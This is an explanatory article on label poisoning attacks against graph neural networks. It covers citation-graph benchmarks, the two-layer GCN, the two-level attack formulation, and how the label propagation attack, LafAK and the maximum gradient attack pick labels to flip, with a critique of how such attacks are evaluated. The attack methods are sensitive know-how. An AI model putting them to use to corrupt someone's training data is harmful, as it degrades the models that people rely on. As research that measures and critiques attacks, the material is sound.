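# Label poisoning attacks on graph neural networks: how they are evaluated and how to compare their strength

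## Node classification and the label poisoning problem

A graph neural network (GNN) is a machine learning model that classifies the nodes of a graph by repeatedly combining each node's features with those of its neighbours. Typical uses are social network analysis, recommendation and the prediction of molecular properties. The model learns from nodes whose classes are already recorded as labels, and in many graphs few nodes are labelled. A label poisoning attack exploits this by changing a small number of labels before training, leaving the rest of the data unchanged, so that the trained model misclassifies other nodes.

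The first label poisoning attacks on graphs date from about 2019, and the literature is still small. Most work on the robustness of GNNs deals with attackers who add or delete edges or alter features. In *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning*, Gosch, Chen and colleagues (2026) still described provable protection against poisoned training data as largely underexplored. Lingam, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2024) argued in *Rethinking Label Poisoning for GNNs* that earlier papers had tested their attacks against an unrealistic defender (the defender is whoever trains, tunes and deploys the model), which makes it very hard to tell from those results how strong the attacks are.

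### A citation graph with few labels

Many of the experiments use Cora-ML, a graph of 2,810 machine learning papers. Each node is a paper and each edge is a citation. A node has 2,879 numerical features drawn from the paper's text and belongs to one of seven topics. For the closely related Cora graph of 2,708 papers, *Graph Signal Processing -- Part III* (2020) lists the seven topics as case-based methods, genetic algorithms, neural networks, probabilistic methods, reinforcement learning, rule learning and theory.

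Two other citation graphs are used almost as often. Citeseer also consists of machine learning papers. Pubmed consists of articles about diabetes, according to *Joint embedding of structure and features via graph convolutional networks* (2019). The table gives the versions that Lingam and colleagues used. Its edge counts for Cora-ML and Citeseer come from *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* (Sabanayagam, Gosch and colleagues, 2024), and its edge count for Pubmed comes from *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks* (Kipf and Welling, 2016).

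| Graph | Nodes | Edges | Features | Classes | Usual training labels | Edges within one class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora-ML | 2,810 | 7,981 | 2,879 | 7 | 140 | 82% |
| Citeseer | 2,110 | 3,668 | 3,703 | 6 | 120 | 80% |
| Pubmed | 19,717 | 44,338 | 500 | 3 | 60 | 84% |

Two papers that report accuracy on "Citeseer" may have used different graphs. Kipf and Welling's version has 3,327 nodes, while the one above has 2,110. Cora-ML also varies. The version that Bojchevski and Günnemann (2017) extracted from an older collection in *Deep Gaussian Embedding of Graphs* has 2,995 nodes, somewhat more than the one the attack papers use.

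The task is semi-supervised node classification, in which a model uses the whole graph, all the features and the classes of a few nodes to predict the classes of the rest. On Cora-ML the usual 140 training labels cover 5 percent of the nodes, and on Pubmed 60 labels cover 0.3 percent. Training uses the features and edges of the unlabelled nodes, but not their classes. Researchers call this the transductive setting. It differs from image classification, where the test images are normally not used during training.

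Experimenters divide the nodes with known classes into three sets. They fit the model's weights to the *training nodes* and use the *validation nodes* to make decisions about training, such as when to stop and which settings to keep. They hide the classes of the *test nodes* from the model and use them only to measure accuracy, the share of test nodes that the model classifies correctly. Kipf and Welling used 20 training nodes per class, 500 validation nodes and 1,000 test nodes, and the attack papers largely kept these numbers.

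### The two-layer GCN

The standard model in these experiments is the graph convolutional network (GCN) that Kipf and Welling introduced. In its usual two-layer form it computes

$$Z = \mathrm{softmax}\big(\hat{A}\,\mathrm{ReLU}(\hat{A} X W^{(0)})\,W^{(1)}\big).$$

$X$ is the feature matrix, with one row per node. $\hat{A}$ describes the edges. It is built from the adjacency matrix $A$, which has a 1 wherever two nodes share an edge, by adding a link from every node to itself and then dividing the entry for nodes $i$ and $j$ by $\sqrt{d_i d_j}$, where $d_i$ is the number of links at node $i$. Multiplying by $\hat{A}$ replaces each node's row with a weighted sum of its own row and its neighbours' rows. $W^{(0)}$ and $W^{(1)}$ are the weights learned in training. ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, and softmax turns each node's final scores into probabilities over the classes. Since $\hat{A}$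 appears twice, a prediction draws on nodes up to two steps away.

Using a node's neighbours makes classification much more accurate. *Deeper Insights into Graph Convolutional Networks for Semi-Supervised Learning* (2018) reports 79.8 percent accuracy for a two-layer GCN and 55.9 percent for a two-layer network that ignored the edges. This fits the last column of the table, because if four citations in five stay within a topic, a paper's neighbours are good evidence of its own topic.

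Training minimises the cross-entropy loss over the labelled nodes,

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{l \in V_l}\sum_{c} Y_{lc}\ln Z_{lc},$$

where $V_l$ is the set of training nodes and $Y_{lc}$ is 1 if node $l$ has the label $c$ and 0 otherwise. The loss is small when the model gives high probability to the recorded label of every training node.

Labels appear in this second formula but not in the first, which affects how an attack works. Like other papers, *Contrastive Adversarial Training for Robust Graph Neural Networks under Label Poisoning* (Bissessur, Bal and Muehlebach, 2026) describes corrupted labels as spreading through the graph by message passing, the exchange of information along edges. For a GCN, this is shorthand. A wrong label directly pulls the weights towards a wrong answer at one node. But all nodes share the weights, and the averaging has already made that node's representation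 similar to its neighbours', so weights that give the wrong answer there will tend to give it at neighbouring nodes too.

There is also very little to counteract a wrong label. A GCN with 64 hidden units, the size that Lingam and colleagues used, has about 185,000 weights on Cora-ML and 140 labels to train on. Such a model can probably fit almost any labels it receives, including wrong ones.

### What counts as label poisoning

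Label poisoning means deliberately changing some training labels before training while leaving features and edges unchanged. Attackers can do this because labels often come from crowd workers or automated processes, and in federated learning, where several parties train one model together, any party can submit false ones. Wrong labels are harder to spot on nodes than on pictures, because people can't tell a node's class by looking at it. To show that tampering with training data is practical, Sabanayagam and colleagues cite Carlini and colleagues, who demonstrated that 60 US dollars would have been enough to poison several widely used web-scale datasets. Those were not graph datasets, so the example is evidence that tampering is feasible in general, but much weaker evidence of how often anyone attacks a GNN this way.

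Labels can also be wrong by accident, and a separate line of research studies this random label noise. It typically assumes that each label flips with a fixed probability, regardless of the node's features. An attacker instead uses the data to choose the flips that do the most damage, which can lower accuracy much more than the same number of random flips. On ogbn-arxiv, a citation graph of about 169,000 papers, Lingam and colleagues measured a test accuracy of 66.9 percent after flipping 5 percent of the training labels at random, and 48.2 percent when their own attack chose the 5 percent. A model's accuracy under random noise is therefore weak evidence of how it will perform under attack.

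In an evasion attack, the attacker alters the input to a trained model at test time, when its weights are fixed, to cause a wrong prediction. An evasion attacker can test a candidate change by running the model once, but a poisoning attacker has to train a new model for each candidate because the weights depend on the change.

Attackers can also poison the edges or features of the training graph. Gosch and colleagues separate label and edge poisoning with two budgets, one for the number of changed labels and one for the number of inserted or deleted edges. Label poisoning is the case where the edge budget is zero. In the transductive setting, a false edge stays in $\hat{A}$ when the model makes its predictions, so it can do harm both directly and through the weights. A false label leaves $\hat{A}$ and $X$ unchanged, so it can harm a GCN only through the weights. The budgets are also hard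 to compare because a graph can have far more edges than training labels. Cora-ML has 7,981 edges and 140 training labels.

### The two-level problem

Lingam and colleagues write the attacker's task as one optimisation problem inside another:

$$H^{*} = \arg\max_{H}\; \mathcal{L}(\theta^{*}; A, X, Y_u)$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad \theta^{*} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathcal{L}(\theta; A, X, H), \qquad \lVert Y_l - H\rVert_0 \le 2\epsilon |V_l|.$$

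The matrix $Y_l$ holds the true labels of the training nodes, one row per node, with a 1 in the column of the correct class and 0 elsewhere. The matrix $H$ has the same shape and holds the labels the defender receives. $\theta$ denotes the model's weights, and $Y_u$ holds the true labels of the test nodes.

The constraint on the right limits the attacker's budget. The expression $\lVert Y_l - H\rVert_0$ counts the entries in which the two matrices differ, and $\epsilon$ is the largest share of the training labels that the attacker may change. The factor 2 is needed because each flip changes two entries, one from 1 to 0 and another from 0 to 1. With 140 training labels and $\epsilon = 0.05$, the attacker can flip at most seven labels.

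In the constraint on the left, the defender trains on $H$ and arrives at the weights $\theta^{*}$. In the first line, the attacker chooses $H$ to make these weights give a high loss on the test nodes. Using the true test labels in that line models the worst case, since it assumes a very well-informed attacker. A less informed attacker can substitute predicted labels.

Solving the problem exactly is NP-hard in general, so no known method does it efficiently for every instance. On Cora-ML, each training label has six wrong alternatives, which gives 840 ways to flip one label, about 350,000 ways to flip two, and roughly $5 \times 10^{16}$ ways to flip seven. Lingam and colleagues measured 10.2 seconds for one configuration of a model on Cora-ML with a modern graphics processor. At that rate, trying every single flip would take about 2.4 hours, every pair about six weeks, and every set of seven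 around 16 billion years. Sabanayagam and colleagues call exhaustive enumeration infeasible beyond one or two flips.

A more efficient search is also difficult, for three reasons. First, problems with many variables are usually solved using the gradient, which measures how a small change in each variable would alter the result, but a label cannot change by a small amount. Zügner and Günnemann (2019) faced the same difficulty with edges, which are either present or absent, in *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks via Meta Learning*. Second, the inner problem, training a GCN, is a long numerical process, and no formula gives $\theta^{*}$ from $H$. Third, the attacker cares about accuracy, which stays constant under small changes in the weights and then jumps when a prediction changes, so practical attacks target a smoother quantity in the hope that this also lowers accuracy.

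Every practical attack is therefore an approximation, and the published ones differ mainly in which part of the problem they simplify. As a result, testing a model with an attack gives only an upper bound on its worst-case accuracy. If an attack that flips seven labels lowers accuracy to 75 percent, the worst-case accuracy for seven flips is 75 percent or lower. If the attack doesn't lower accuracy, the model may be robust, or the attack may have missed the flips that would have lowered it.

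### Trying every flip on 93 nodes

On a small enough graph, the strongest attack can be found exactly by trying every possible one. Lingam and colleagues took a 93-node piece of Cora-ML with three classes and split it in ten different ways into 19 training, 19 validation and 55 test nodes. With a budget of one flip, each split allows 38 attacks, because each of the 19 training nodes can be given either of two wrong labels. They tried all 38 on every split. The GCN's accuracy averaged 81.27 percent with clean labels (a spread of 5.64 points) and 64.36 percent under the worst single flip (a spread of 6.26 points).

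The number of nodes the model classified correctly fell from about 45 out of 55 to about 35. One wrong label caused roughly nine additional errors elsewhere in the graph.

Since the search was exhaustive, the result doesn't depend on anyone's skill at designing attacks. In the larger experiments, by contrast, an attack may look strong or weak because of how it searches. The exhaustive search shows that a single label can matter this much to a GCN, at least on some graphs.

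The size of the drop may not carry over to larger graphs. One label in 19 is 5.3 percent of the training set, and each class has only about six training labels, so moving one to a different class is a serious disturbance. Seven flips on the full Cora-ML are about the same share. There, the strongest attack that Lingam and colleagues built left a GCN at 76.6 percent accuracy with a 5 percent budget, and in a separate experiment of theirs a GCN trained on 140 clean labels scored 85.3 percent. This suggests a loss closer to nine points than seventeen. Larger graphs may be more robust, or the attack may have missed a more damaging set of flips. Nobody can tell which, because an exhaustive search is infeasible on the full graph.

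Unless one retrains the GCN several times for each flip, a little of the measured 17-point damage is luck. Training starts from random weights, so the same labels can produce somewhat different accuracies from run to run, and with 55 test nodes, each one accounts for 1.8 points of accuracy. The lowest of 38 noisy scores will lie below the average even if no flip has any effect. Still, luck is unlikely to explain most of the damage.

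Testing with a budget of one label also doesn't show how flips combine. Two flips might reinforce each other, or the second might add little to the effect of the first. Most published comparisons between attacks use budgets of many labels, where a good choice of flips differs from a poor one in how the flips combine.

### Attack strength

The natural measure of an attack is the accuracy that a defender loses by training on the poisoned labels. If $D$ stands for everything the defender does between receiving labels and deploying a model, then the strength of a set of poisoned labels $H$ is

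$$\Delta(H, D) = \mathrm{acc}(D(Y_l)) - \mathrm{acc}(D(H)).$$

Both terms require training from scratch, because the attack changes the training data and a model trained on clean labels would be unaffected. Both must also use the same defender $D$, because a drop in accuracy is only meaningful relative to what that defender would have achieved with clean labels. For example, a defender that always predicts the same class loses no accuracy under any attack.

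The measured strength of an attack depends on the defender's model as well as the attack, and there is no obvious way to remove that dependence. Sabanayagam and colleagues give an example with the Karate Club network, a graph of friendships in a sports club. They computed the worst single label flip exactly for an idealised GCN of infinite width and found that it reduced accuracy by 50 percent. When they removed the ReLU, which leaves a simpler linear model, the worst-case robustness was much higher on the same graph with the same budget.

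An attack's measured strength depends on the defender's practices as well as the model. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating GNNs Under Label Poisoning Attacks*, an early workshop version of the critique, Lingam and colleagues (2023) found that correcting the evaluation changed measured performance on Cora-ML by up to 19.37 percent. In some settings, the best published attacks did no better than flipping labels at random. A change that large exceeds most reported differences between attacks, so a ranking obtained with one assumed defender may not hold for another.

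The two-level problem also assumes a particular defender. Its inner line describes someone who only finds the weights that minimise the training loss, but real defenders do more. In the original GCN experiments, Kipf and Welling used the validation nodes to choose the number of hidden units and the strength of regularisation (the measures that keep a model from fitting its training data too closely), and they stopped training once the validation loss had not fallen for ten rounds in a row. These choices all depend on the validation labels, some of which an attacker may also have changed.

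## Earlier attacks and how they choose labels to flip

An attacker who may flip seven labels must choose which seven training nodes to relabel and which wrong class to give each of them. Five methods from before 2024 are the usual baselines. Random flipping and degree-based flipping follow a fixed rule and use no model. The label propagation attack, LafAK and the maximum gradient attack each replace the GCN with a surrogate, a simpler model whose predictions follow from the training labels by a formula, and search for the labels that most degrade the surrogate's predictions. The attacker passes those labels to the defender, hoping that they will also degrade the GCN's predictions.

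### Random and degree-based flips

Random flipping picks training nodes at random, up to the budget, and gives each one a random wrong class. The attacker doesn't need to know the features, edges or test labels. Researchers use it mainly as a baseline, because searching for harmful flips has little point if random flips do as much damage.

Degree-based flipping relabels the training nodes with the highest degree, meaning the most neighbours. In the version that Lingam and colleagues tested, the new class is a random wrong one, as in random flipping, so the method differs only in which nodes it relabels. The usual justification is that a well-connected node influences many others. This makes sense for methods that pass labels along edges, but it is less convincing for a GCN, where a wrong label acts only through the shared weights and the matrix $\hat{A}$ scales down the links of high-degree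 nodes. A high-degree node might still be a good target because its representation averages over many neighbours. It is therefore probably typical of its class, and weights that misclassify it may also misclassify much of the class.

Researchers still use the heuristic. *Adversarial Attacks on Locally Private Graph Neural Networks* (Varun, Hong and colleagues, 2026) studies GNNs that protect privacy by adding noise to features and labels. Its label attack selects nodes by a measure such as degree and then flips their labels at random.

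### The label propagation attack

In *A Unified Framework for Data Poisoning Attack to Graph-based Semi-supervised Learning*, Liu, Si and colleagues (2019) attacked label propagation rather than a GNN. Label propagation is an older method with no weights to learn. It spreads the known labels across a network of similar items until every unlabelled item has a score.

Their data had no edges either. They built a network from the features by giving each pair of items the similarity $S_{ij} = \exp(-\gamma\lVert x_i - x_j\rVert^2)$, which is close to 1 for items with nearly identical features and close to 0 for very different ones. The parameter $\gamma$, which they call the kernel width, sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. With two classes, the labels are $+1$ and $-1$. Label propagation keeps the known labels fixed and chooses the remaining scores to minimise

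$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_{i,j} S_{ij}\,(\hat{y}_i - \hat{y}_j)^2,$$

a sum that is small when similar items have similar scores. At the minimum, each unlabelled item's score is the average of all the other items' scores, weighted by similarity. Solving these equations together gives

$$\hat{y}_u = (D_{uu} - S_{uu})^{-1} S_{ul}\, y_l = K y_l.$$

Here $y_l$ holds the training labels, $S_{ul}$ the similarities between unlabelled and labelled items, and $S_{uu}$ those among the unlabelled items. $D_{uu}$ is a diagonal matrix with each unlabelled item's total similarity to all other items. A positive score means one class and a negative score the other.

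The matrix $K$ doesn't depend on the labels, so an attacker needs to compute it only once. Its entries are never negative and each row sums to 1, so every prediction is a weighted vote of the training labels. Suppose three training labels have weights of 0.55, 0.25 and 0.20 for some item, and the labels are $+1$, $+1$ and $-1$. The score is 0.6. Flipping the first label lowers the score to $-0.5$ and changes the prediction, while flipping the second lowers the score only to 0.1 and leaves the prediction unchanged.

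This formula removes the inner half of the two-level problem. To find out what a set of flips would do to label propagation, the attacker multiplies a matrix by a vector and never retrains anything. The remaining task is

$$\min_{\delta}\; -\frac{1}{2}\big\lVert \mathrm{sign}\big(K(y_l \odot \delta)\big) - y_u\big\rVert^2 \quad\text{with at most } c \text{ entries of } \delta \text{ equal to } -1.$$

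The vector $\delta$ has one entry per training label, $-1$ to flip it and $+1$ to keep it, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. Every wrong prediction adds the same amount to the squared distance, so the objective counts errors. The number of possible vectors $\delta$ is still enormous, so Liu, Si and colleagues proposed two approximate solvers.

The *greedy solver* starts with clean labels, tries each possible flip, keeps the one that causes the most errors, and repeats until it reaches the budget. With 1,000 labels and 30 flips, it tests nearly 30,000 candidates, each requiring one matrix multiplication. Its weakness is that it never revises a choice and evaluates each flip alone. If three positive labels have weights of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 for an item, flipping any two changes the prediction but flipping only one does not, so at the first step none of these flips adds an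 error on that item.

The *probabilistic solver* gives every label a probability $\alpha_i$ of being flipped and adjusts all the probabilities together. It minimises

$$-\frac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{z}\Big[\big\lVert \tanh\big(K(y_l \odot z)\big) - y_u\big\rVert^2\Big] + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\alpha\rVert^2,$$

where $z$ is a random version of $\delta$ in which entry $i$ is $-1$ with probability $\alpha_i$. The smooth function tanh replaces the sign, which has no useful gradient. The random entries also jump between two values, so the solver replaces each one with a number between $-1$ and $1$:

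$$z_i = \frac{2}{1 + \exp\!\big(\tfrac{1}{\tau}\big(\log\tfrac{\alpha_i}{1-\alpha_i} + G_i\big)\big)} - 1.$$

The random noise $G_i$ is the difference between two draws from a Gumbel distribution, and as the temperature $\tau$ approaches zero, $z_i$ approaches $\pm 1$. Because the noise is a separate term, the solver can sample it and compute how the loss changes with each $\alpha_i$. The term with $\lambda$ keeps the probabilities low, but the solver enforces the budget only at the end, by flipping the $c$ labels with the highest probabilities.

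The classification tests used two datasets with two classes each, one of 26,014 images of the handwritten digits 1 and 7 and one of 20,242 newswire articles. On the digits, three flips lowered accuracy from 98.46 percent to 50 percent, the same as random guessing. The abstract gives a lower count of two flips among 50 labels. With 1,000 labels, about five flips on the digits and about 30 on the articles raised the error rate to roughly 50 percent. Flipping labels at random, by degree or by PageRank (a measure of a node's importance in a network) lowered accuracy far less. The main results came from the greedy solver, but the probabilistic solver did better at the larger budgets in a separate comparison on the articles.

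A drop to 50 percent after so few flips is plausible for label propagation, though it might not be for other models. If a labelled image lies close to a large cluster of unlabelled images and far from the other labelled ones, its label largely determines the predictions for the whole cluster, so flipping that label changes them all. With more labelled images, each has less influence, and Liu, Si and colleagues found that models with more labels resisted better.

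The attacker in these tests knew the true test labels and the exact kernel width. Knowing the test labels made little difference. When the attacker used label propagation's predictions instead, the solver chose the same flips in every case except a budget of one on the articles. An error in the kernel width weakened the attack more if the attacker guessed too high. High values of $\gamma$ leave the items nearly isolated from each other, so flipping an item's label has little effect on its neighbours.

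This attack needs some adaptation to work on a citation graph, because its matrix comes from the features and leaves out the citations. Lingam and colleagues give this omission as a reason for the attack's limited effect on GNNs.

### LafAK

*Adversarial label-flipping attack and defense for graph neural networks* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2020) presented LafAK, the first label-flipping attack designed for GNNs, and a defence based on the graph's communities. Like the earlier label propagation attack, LafAK uses a formula for the inner problem and a smooth search over flips, but its formula comes from a GCN.

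The derivation starts by deleting the ReLU from the two-layer GCN. The two weight matrices then merge into one, $\theta$, and the model becomes $\mathrm{softmax}(\hat{A}^2 X\theta)$. Researchers call this simplified model SGC. The matrix $\hat{X} = \hat{A}^2X$ holds each node's features after two rounds of averaging over neighbours, and it contains nothing to learn, so training reduces to logistic regression on $\hat{X}$. No formula gives the best weights for logistic regression either. LafAK therefore also replaces the cross-entropy loss with a squared loss, which turns the task into ridge regression:

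$$\theta^{*} = \arg\min_{\theta}\,\lVert \hat{X}_l\theta - y_l\rVert^2 + \lambda\lVert\theta\rVert^2 = (\hat{X}_l^{\top}\hat{X}_l + \lambda I)^{-1}\hat{X}_l^{\top}y_l.$$

The subscript $l$ selects the rows of the training nodes, and $y_l$ again holds labels of $+1$ and $-1$. The penalty $\lambda$ discourages large weights. Without it, the weights for Cora-ML would have no unique solution, since there are 2,879 of them and at most 140 labels.

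Multiplying the test nodes' rows by these weights gives the nodes' scores, $\hat{X}_u\theta^{*} = M y_l$, which has the same form as $K y_l$. Here $M = \hat{X}_u(\hat{X}_l^{\top}\hat{X}_l + \lambda I)^{-1}\hat{X}_l^{\top}$ is another matrix that doesn't depend on the labels. Both attacks treat the defender as a fixed table of how much each training label counts towards each test prediction, and they differ mainly in how they compute its entries. The entries of $M$ reflect the graph's edges. They can also be negative, so a training label can push a test node towards the opposite class, which can't happen in label propagation.

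For the outer problem, LafAK needs a smooth approximation of the number of errors. *图神经网络的对抗标签翻转攻击与防御* (2021), a Chinese-language explanation by the method's first author, Zhang Mengmei (张梦玫), describes a steep but smooth curve that approximates the jump between a correct and a wrong prediction. LafAK uses this instead of the loss on the test nodes because the attacker could increase that loss by making many correct predictions less confident without making any of them wrong. As in the probabilistic solver, the flips become probabilities. Gradient descent adjusts them, and the attack then flips the labels with the highest probabilities, up to the budget. According to Zhang, LafAK did more damage than a version with label propagation's formula and than a version with a squared error in place of the smooth error count.

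LafAK handles only two classes because it flips a label by multiplying it by $-1$, which turns one class into the other. One number per node is therefore enough to specify the attack. With seven classes, a node could receive any of six wrong labels, and the attack would need a row of numbers for each node. On a seven-class graph such as Cora-ML, LafAK's standard implementation computes the attack only on nodes from the two most frequent classes and swaps labels between them. The defender still trains on the full graph with all seven classes. Later experiments found that restricting the flips to two classes makes the attack stronger.

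Flipping labels only between the two most frequent classes caps the budget. Once every label in both classes has changed, no flips remain and the damage stops growing. A GCN trained on fully swapped labels can tell the two classes apart as well as before but gives each the other's name, while Cora-ML's other five classes lose little accuracy. Lingam and colleagues put the cap on this dataset at no more than 20 percent of the training labels. With exactly 20 labels in each of the seven classes, it would be 40 out of 140, or 29 percent. To test larger budgets, they extended the attack to the next two most frequent classes after flipping every label in the first pair.

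The best-known result for LafAK comes from Polblogs, a network of 1,490 political blogs labeled by party affiliation, with 40 labels available for training. Flipping four of those 40 labels lowered a GCN's test accuracy by about 29 percent, while four random flips lowered it by an average of 2.51 percent. Zhang reports that LafAK beat random flips, degree-based flips and the label propagation attack across four datasets. The poisoned labels also harmed GAT and GIN, two other types of GNN, and the damage changed little when the attacker used a GCN's predictions instead of the true test labels.

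Polblogs suits a two-class attack because every node belongs to one of the two classes. On Cora-ML, Bissessur and colleagues measured 82.7 percent accuracy for a GCN with clean labels. Under LafAK, accuracy fell to 80.1 percent with 5 percent of the labels poisoned, 73.7 percent with 10 percent, 61.5 percent with 20 percent and 52.0 percent with 30 percent. Poisoning 10 percent of the labels thus lowered accuracy by nine points, much less than the same share did on Polblogs, though the two experiments differ in more than the number of classes.

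### The maximum gradient attack

Liu, Huang and Yi argued in *Adversarial Label Poisoning Attack on Graph Neural Networks via Label Propagation* (2022) that an attacker could ignore the neural network. They relied on a finding by Dong and colleagues (2021) about decoupled GCNs, which process the features in one stage and average over neighbours in another. Training such a model is essentially equivalent to spreading the known labels through the graph and then training an ordinary network on the resulting labels. If so, attacking the spreading step alone should poison the whole model.

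The surrogate is again a matrix times the training labels, $\bar{A}y_l$. The paper tries three versions of $\bar{A}$: the feature-based matrix $K$ from the label propagation attack, a power of the GCN's own $\hat{A}$, and a PageRank matrix that lets a label's influence reach further through the graph. The labels are now class numbers from 0 upwards, such as 0 to 6 on Cora-ML. The attacker wants a large value of

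$$E(y) = \frac{1}{2}\lVert \bar{A}y - \hat{y}_u\rVert^2, \qquad \nabla E(y) = \bar{A}^{\top}(\bar{A}y - \hat{y}_u),$$

where $\hat{y}_u$ holds predicted labels for the test nodes, or the true ones if the attacker knows them. With a budget of $c$ labels, the attack proceeds as follows:

1. Start from the clean training labels.
2. Compute the gradient of $E$ at the current labels.
3. Select the $c$ training nodes with the largest gradients.
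4. Restore the clean labels everywhere, then set the labels of the selected nodes to the "max label class".
5. Return to step 2 until the chosen number of rounds is complete. The authors recommend two rounds.

This takes much less computation than the greedy solver because one gradient is enough to rank all the training nodes. But the gradient measures the effect of changing each label while the others stay fixed, so the ranking takes little account of how $c$ changes would combine.

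Lingam and colleagues describe the rule in step 4 as choosing the wrong class with the highest index. Class numbers are arbitrary, so renumbering the seven topics of Cora-ML would not change the graph or the GCN, but the attack would move labels into a different topic. With the usual 20 training labels per class and a budget of 30 percent, the attack could move 42 labels into one class, which would then hold 62 of the 140 training labels. A model trained on these labels will probably predict that class far too often, and the drop in accuracy depends on how many test nodes belong to it.

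Renumbering the classes can also change which nodes the attack selects, because the formula treats class numbers as quantities. A test node drawn equally towards classes 0 and 6 gets a score of 3, the number of an unrelated class. If class 6 were numbered 1, the score would be 0.5. The other two learned attacks avoid this problem by using only two classes, where $+1$ and $-1$ are interchangeable.

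Suppose the attacker doesn't know the test labels and predicts them with the same matrix it uses for the attack, so that $\hat{y}_u = \bar{A}y_l$. Then $\bar{A}y - \hat{y}_u$ and every entry of the gradient are exactly zero at the clean labels. Unless the implementation rounds the predictions to whole classes, the selection in the first round is arbitrary, and the second round builds on it. This doesn't happen when the attacker uses different matrices for the attack and the predictions, as Liu, Huang and Yi did when they compared the robustness of several models.

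They plotted accuracy for budgets of up to 50 percent of the labels on Cora-ML, Citeseer, Pubmed and a network of 18,333 academic co-authors. Their main claim is that their attack, without access to the model's weights, is as effective as LafAK against a GCN. For this comparison they built an extended LafAK that could relabel any training node and gave it the same target class as their own attack, so the comparison mostly tests how the two methods choose nodes. They also concluded that an attacker doesn't need the edges, since the feature-based matrix worked about as well as the two that use the graph.

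Their attack was more effective and more stable when it used predicted test labels instead of the true ones. Knowing the true labels can't make the best possible attack worse, because the attacker could always ignore them. The result therefore suggests that their attack was not close to optimal and that the search missed stronger sets of flips.

### The set-ups behind the claims

LafAK and the maximum gradient attack were both tested on GNNs under the default evaluation, a set of conditions that Lingam and colleagues found throughout the earlier work. On Cora-ML, the defender had the usual balanced set of 140 training labels and 500 validation labels, and the attacker could change only the training labels. The defender kept the model's default hyperparameters (settings fixed before training, such as the learning rate), and the papers did not report the standard deviation across data splits.

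The 2019 study tested label propagation on data without edges, so the match is only partial. The study chose the labelled items at random and used validation to set the kernel width.

| | Label propagation attack | LafAK | Maximum gradient attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main model under attack | Label propagation | GCN | GCN |
| Classification data | Digit images, newswire articles | Four datasets, including Polblogs and Pubmed | Cora-ML, Citeseer, Pubmed, co-author network; newswire articles for label propagation |
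| Choice of labelled nodes | Random | Same number per class | Same number per class |
| Validation labels | Used to set the kernel width | Clean, more numerous than the training labels | Clean, more numerous than the training labels; training stops after 100 rounds without a lower validation loss |
| Model settings | Kernel width tuned | Defaults | Defaults, with at most 2,000 training rounds |
| Spread across splits | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |

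## How data splits and clean validation labels distort the result

At a workshop of the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) in 2023, Lingam and colleagues named five faults in how researchers had tested label poisoning attacks. They presented new attacks at a second workshop later that year, and in May 2024 they combined this work in a full ICLR paper that lists six faults. According to that paper, earlier studies gave the defender far more validation labels than training labels, did not report how results varied across data splits, attacked only undefended models, labelled the same number of nodes in every class, did not tune the models, and assumed that every validation label was clean.

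The abstract on the ICLR website criticises "the entire literature", while the paper itself criticises only the works it examined. The narrower claim is more accurate, because only three learned attacks existed and the oldest, the 2019 label propagation attack, came from a study that chose its labelled items at random.

Three of the faults concern the labels that the defender has to work with, and correcting them doesn't always make an attack look weaker.

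### Validation sets larger than the training set

In the default evaluation, the defender keeps 500 labels for validation and trains on 140 for Cora-ML and 60 for Pubmed. Someone who had paid for the 640 Cora-ML labels would be unlikely to reserve 78 percent of them for deciding when to stop training.

The habit of validating on more labels than the model trains on predates graph attacks. Oliver, Odena and colleagues traced it to how researchers build test problems for semi-supervised learning (*Realistic Evaluation of Deep Semi-Supervised Learning Algorithms*, 2018). Researchers take a fully labelled dataset, hide most of the training labels to imitate scarcity, and leave the validation set unchanged. On SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, many papers trained on 1,000 labels and validated on about 7,000. Oliver and colleagues pointed out that in a real application, those 7,000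 labels would be the training set.

A large validation set distorts the measured strength of an attack in two opposite ways. It keeps labels out of training, which makes the attack look stronger. Seven wrong labels are 5 percent of a 140-label training set, but would be 1.1 percent if 500 validation labels were added to it. A large validation set also lets the defender measure the model's performance unusually precisely, which helps in deciding when to stop training and which settings to use, and makes the attack look weaker.

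Hoeffding's inequality, which Oliver and colleagues used for this purpose, gives an idea of the precision:

$$P\big(|\bar{V} - \mathbb{E}[V]| < p\big) > 1 - 2\exp(-2np^2).$$

Here $\bar{V}$ is the error measured on $n$ validation examples, $\mathbb{E}[V]$ is the model's true error, and $p$ is the largest acceptable gap between them. For 95 percent confidence, $p = \sqrt{\ln 40/(2n)}$. This is 6.1 percentage points with 500 validation labels, 11.5 points with 140 and 17.5 points with 60. Getting within one point would take nearly 20,000 labels. These numbers are only a guide, because the inequality covers the worst case and assumes independent examples, which linked nodes are not. Comparing them is more useful, and shows that going from 500 labels to 140 nearly doubles the uncertainty.

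Lingam and colleagues corrected the oversized validation set by making it the same size as the training set. Their defender has 140 training and 140 validation labels on Cora-ML, 120 of each on Citeseer and 60 of each on Pubmed, and all other nodes are used for testing. Because this removes the surplus labels instead of letting the defender train on them, it measures the effect of less precise validation. It doesn't measure how well a defender with 640 labels could have resisted the attack by training on most of them, although that was the more serious complaint. When they corrected the set-up for LafAK one fault at a time, choosing the labelled nodes at random and tuning the model both mattered more, on average, than shrinking the validation set.

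Splitting the labels equally between training and validation is only a convention. Oliver and colleagues thought a validation set one tenth the size of the training set was realistic, which for 280 labels would mean about 255 for training and 25 for validation. A defender could also use cross-validation, training ten times on nine tenths of the labels and validating on the remaining tenth each time. At the roughly ten seconds per run that Lingam and colleagues measured on Cora-ML, this would take under two minutes per model configuration. The split also affects comparisons between models. Label propagation needs no validation set, so it can learn from all 280 labels, while a GCN with an equal split learns from 140.

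One could defend the large validation set as a way to keep luck out of the comparison, and an experiment by Oliver and colleagues lends this some support. They took models trained with different methods on 1,000 SVHN labels and scored each one on ten separate validation sets of a given size. They could tell some of the methods apart with 1,000 validation labels, but not with 100. Because two models may do poorly on the same images, the difference between their scores could be steadier than either score. Oliver and colleagues measured these differences too, but they still varied too much to separate the methods.

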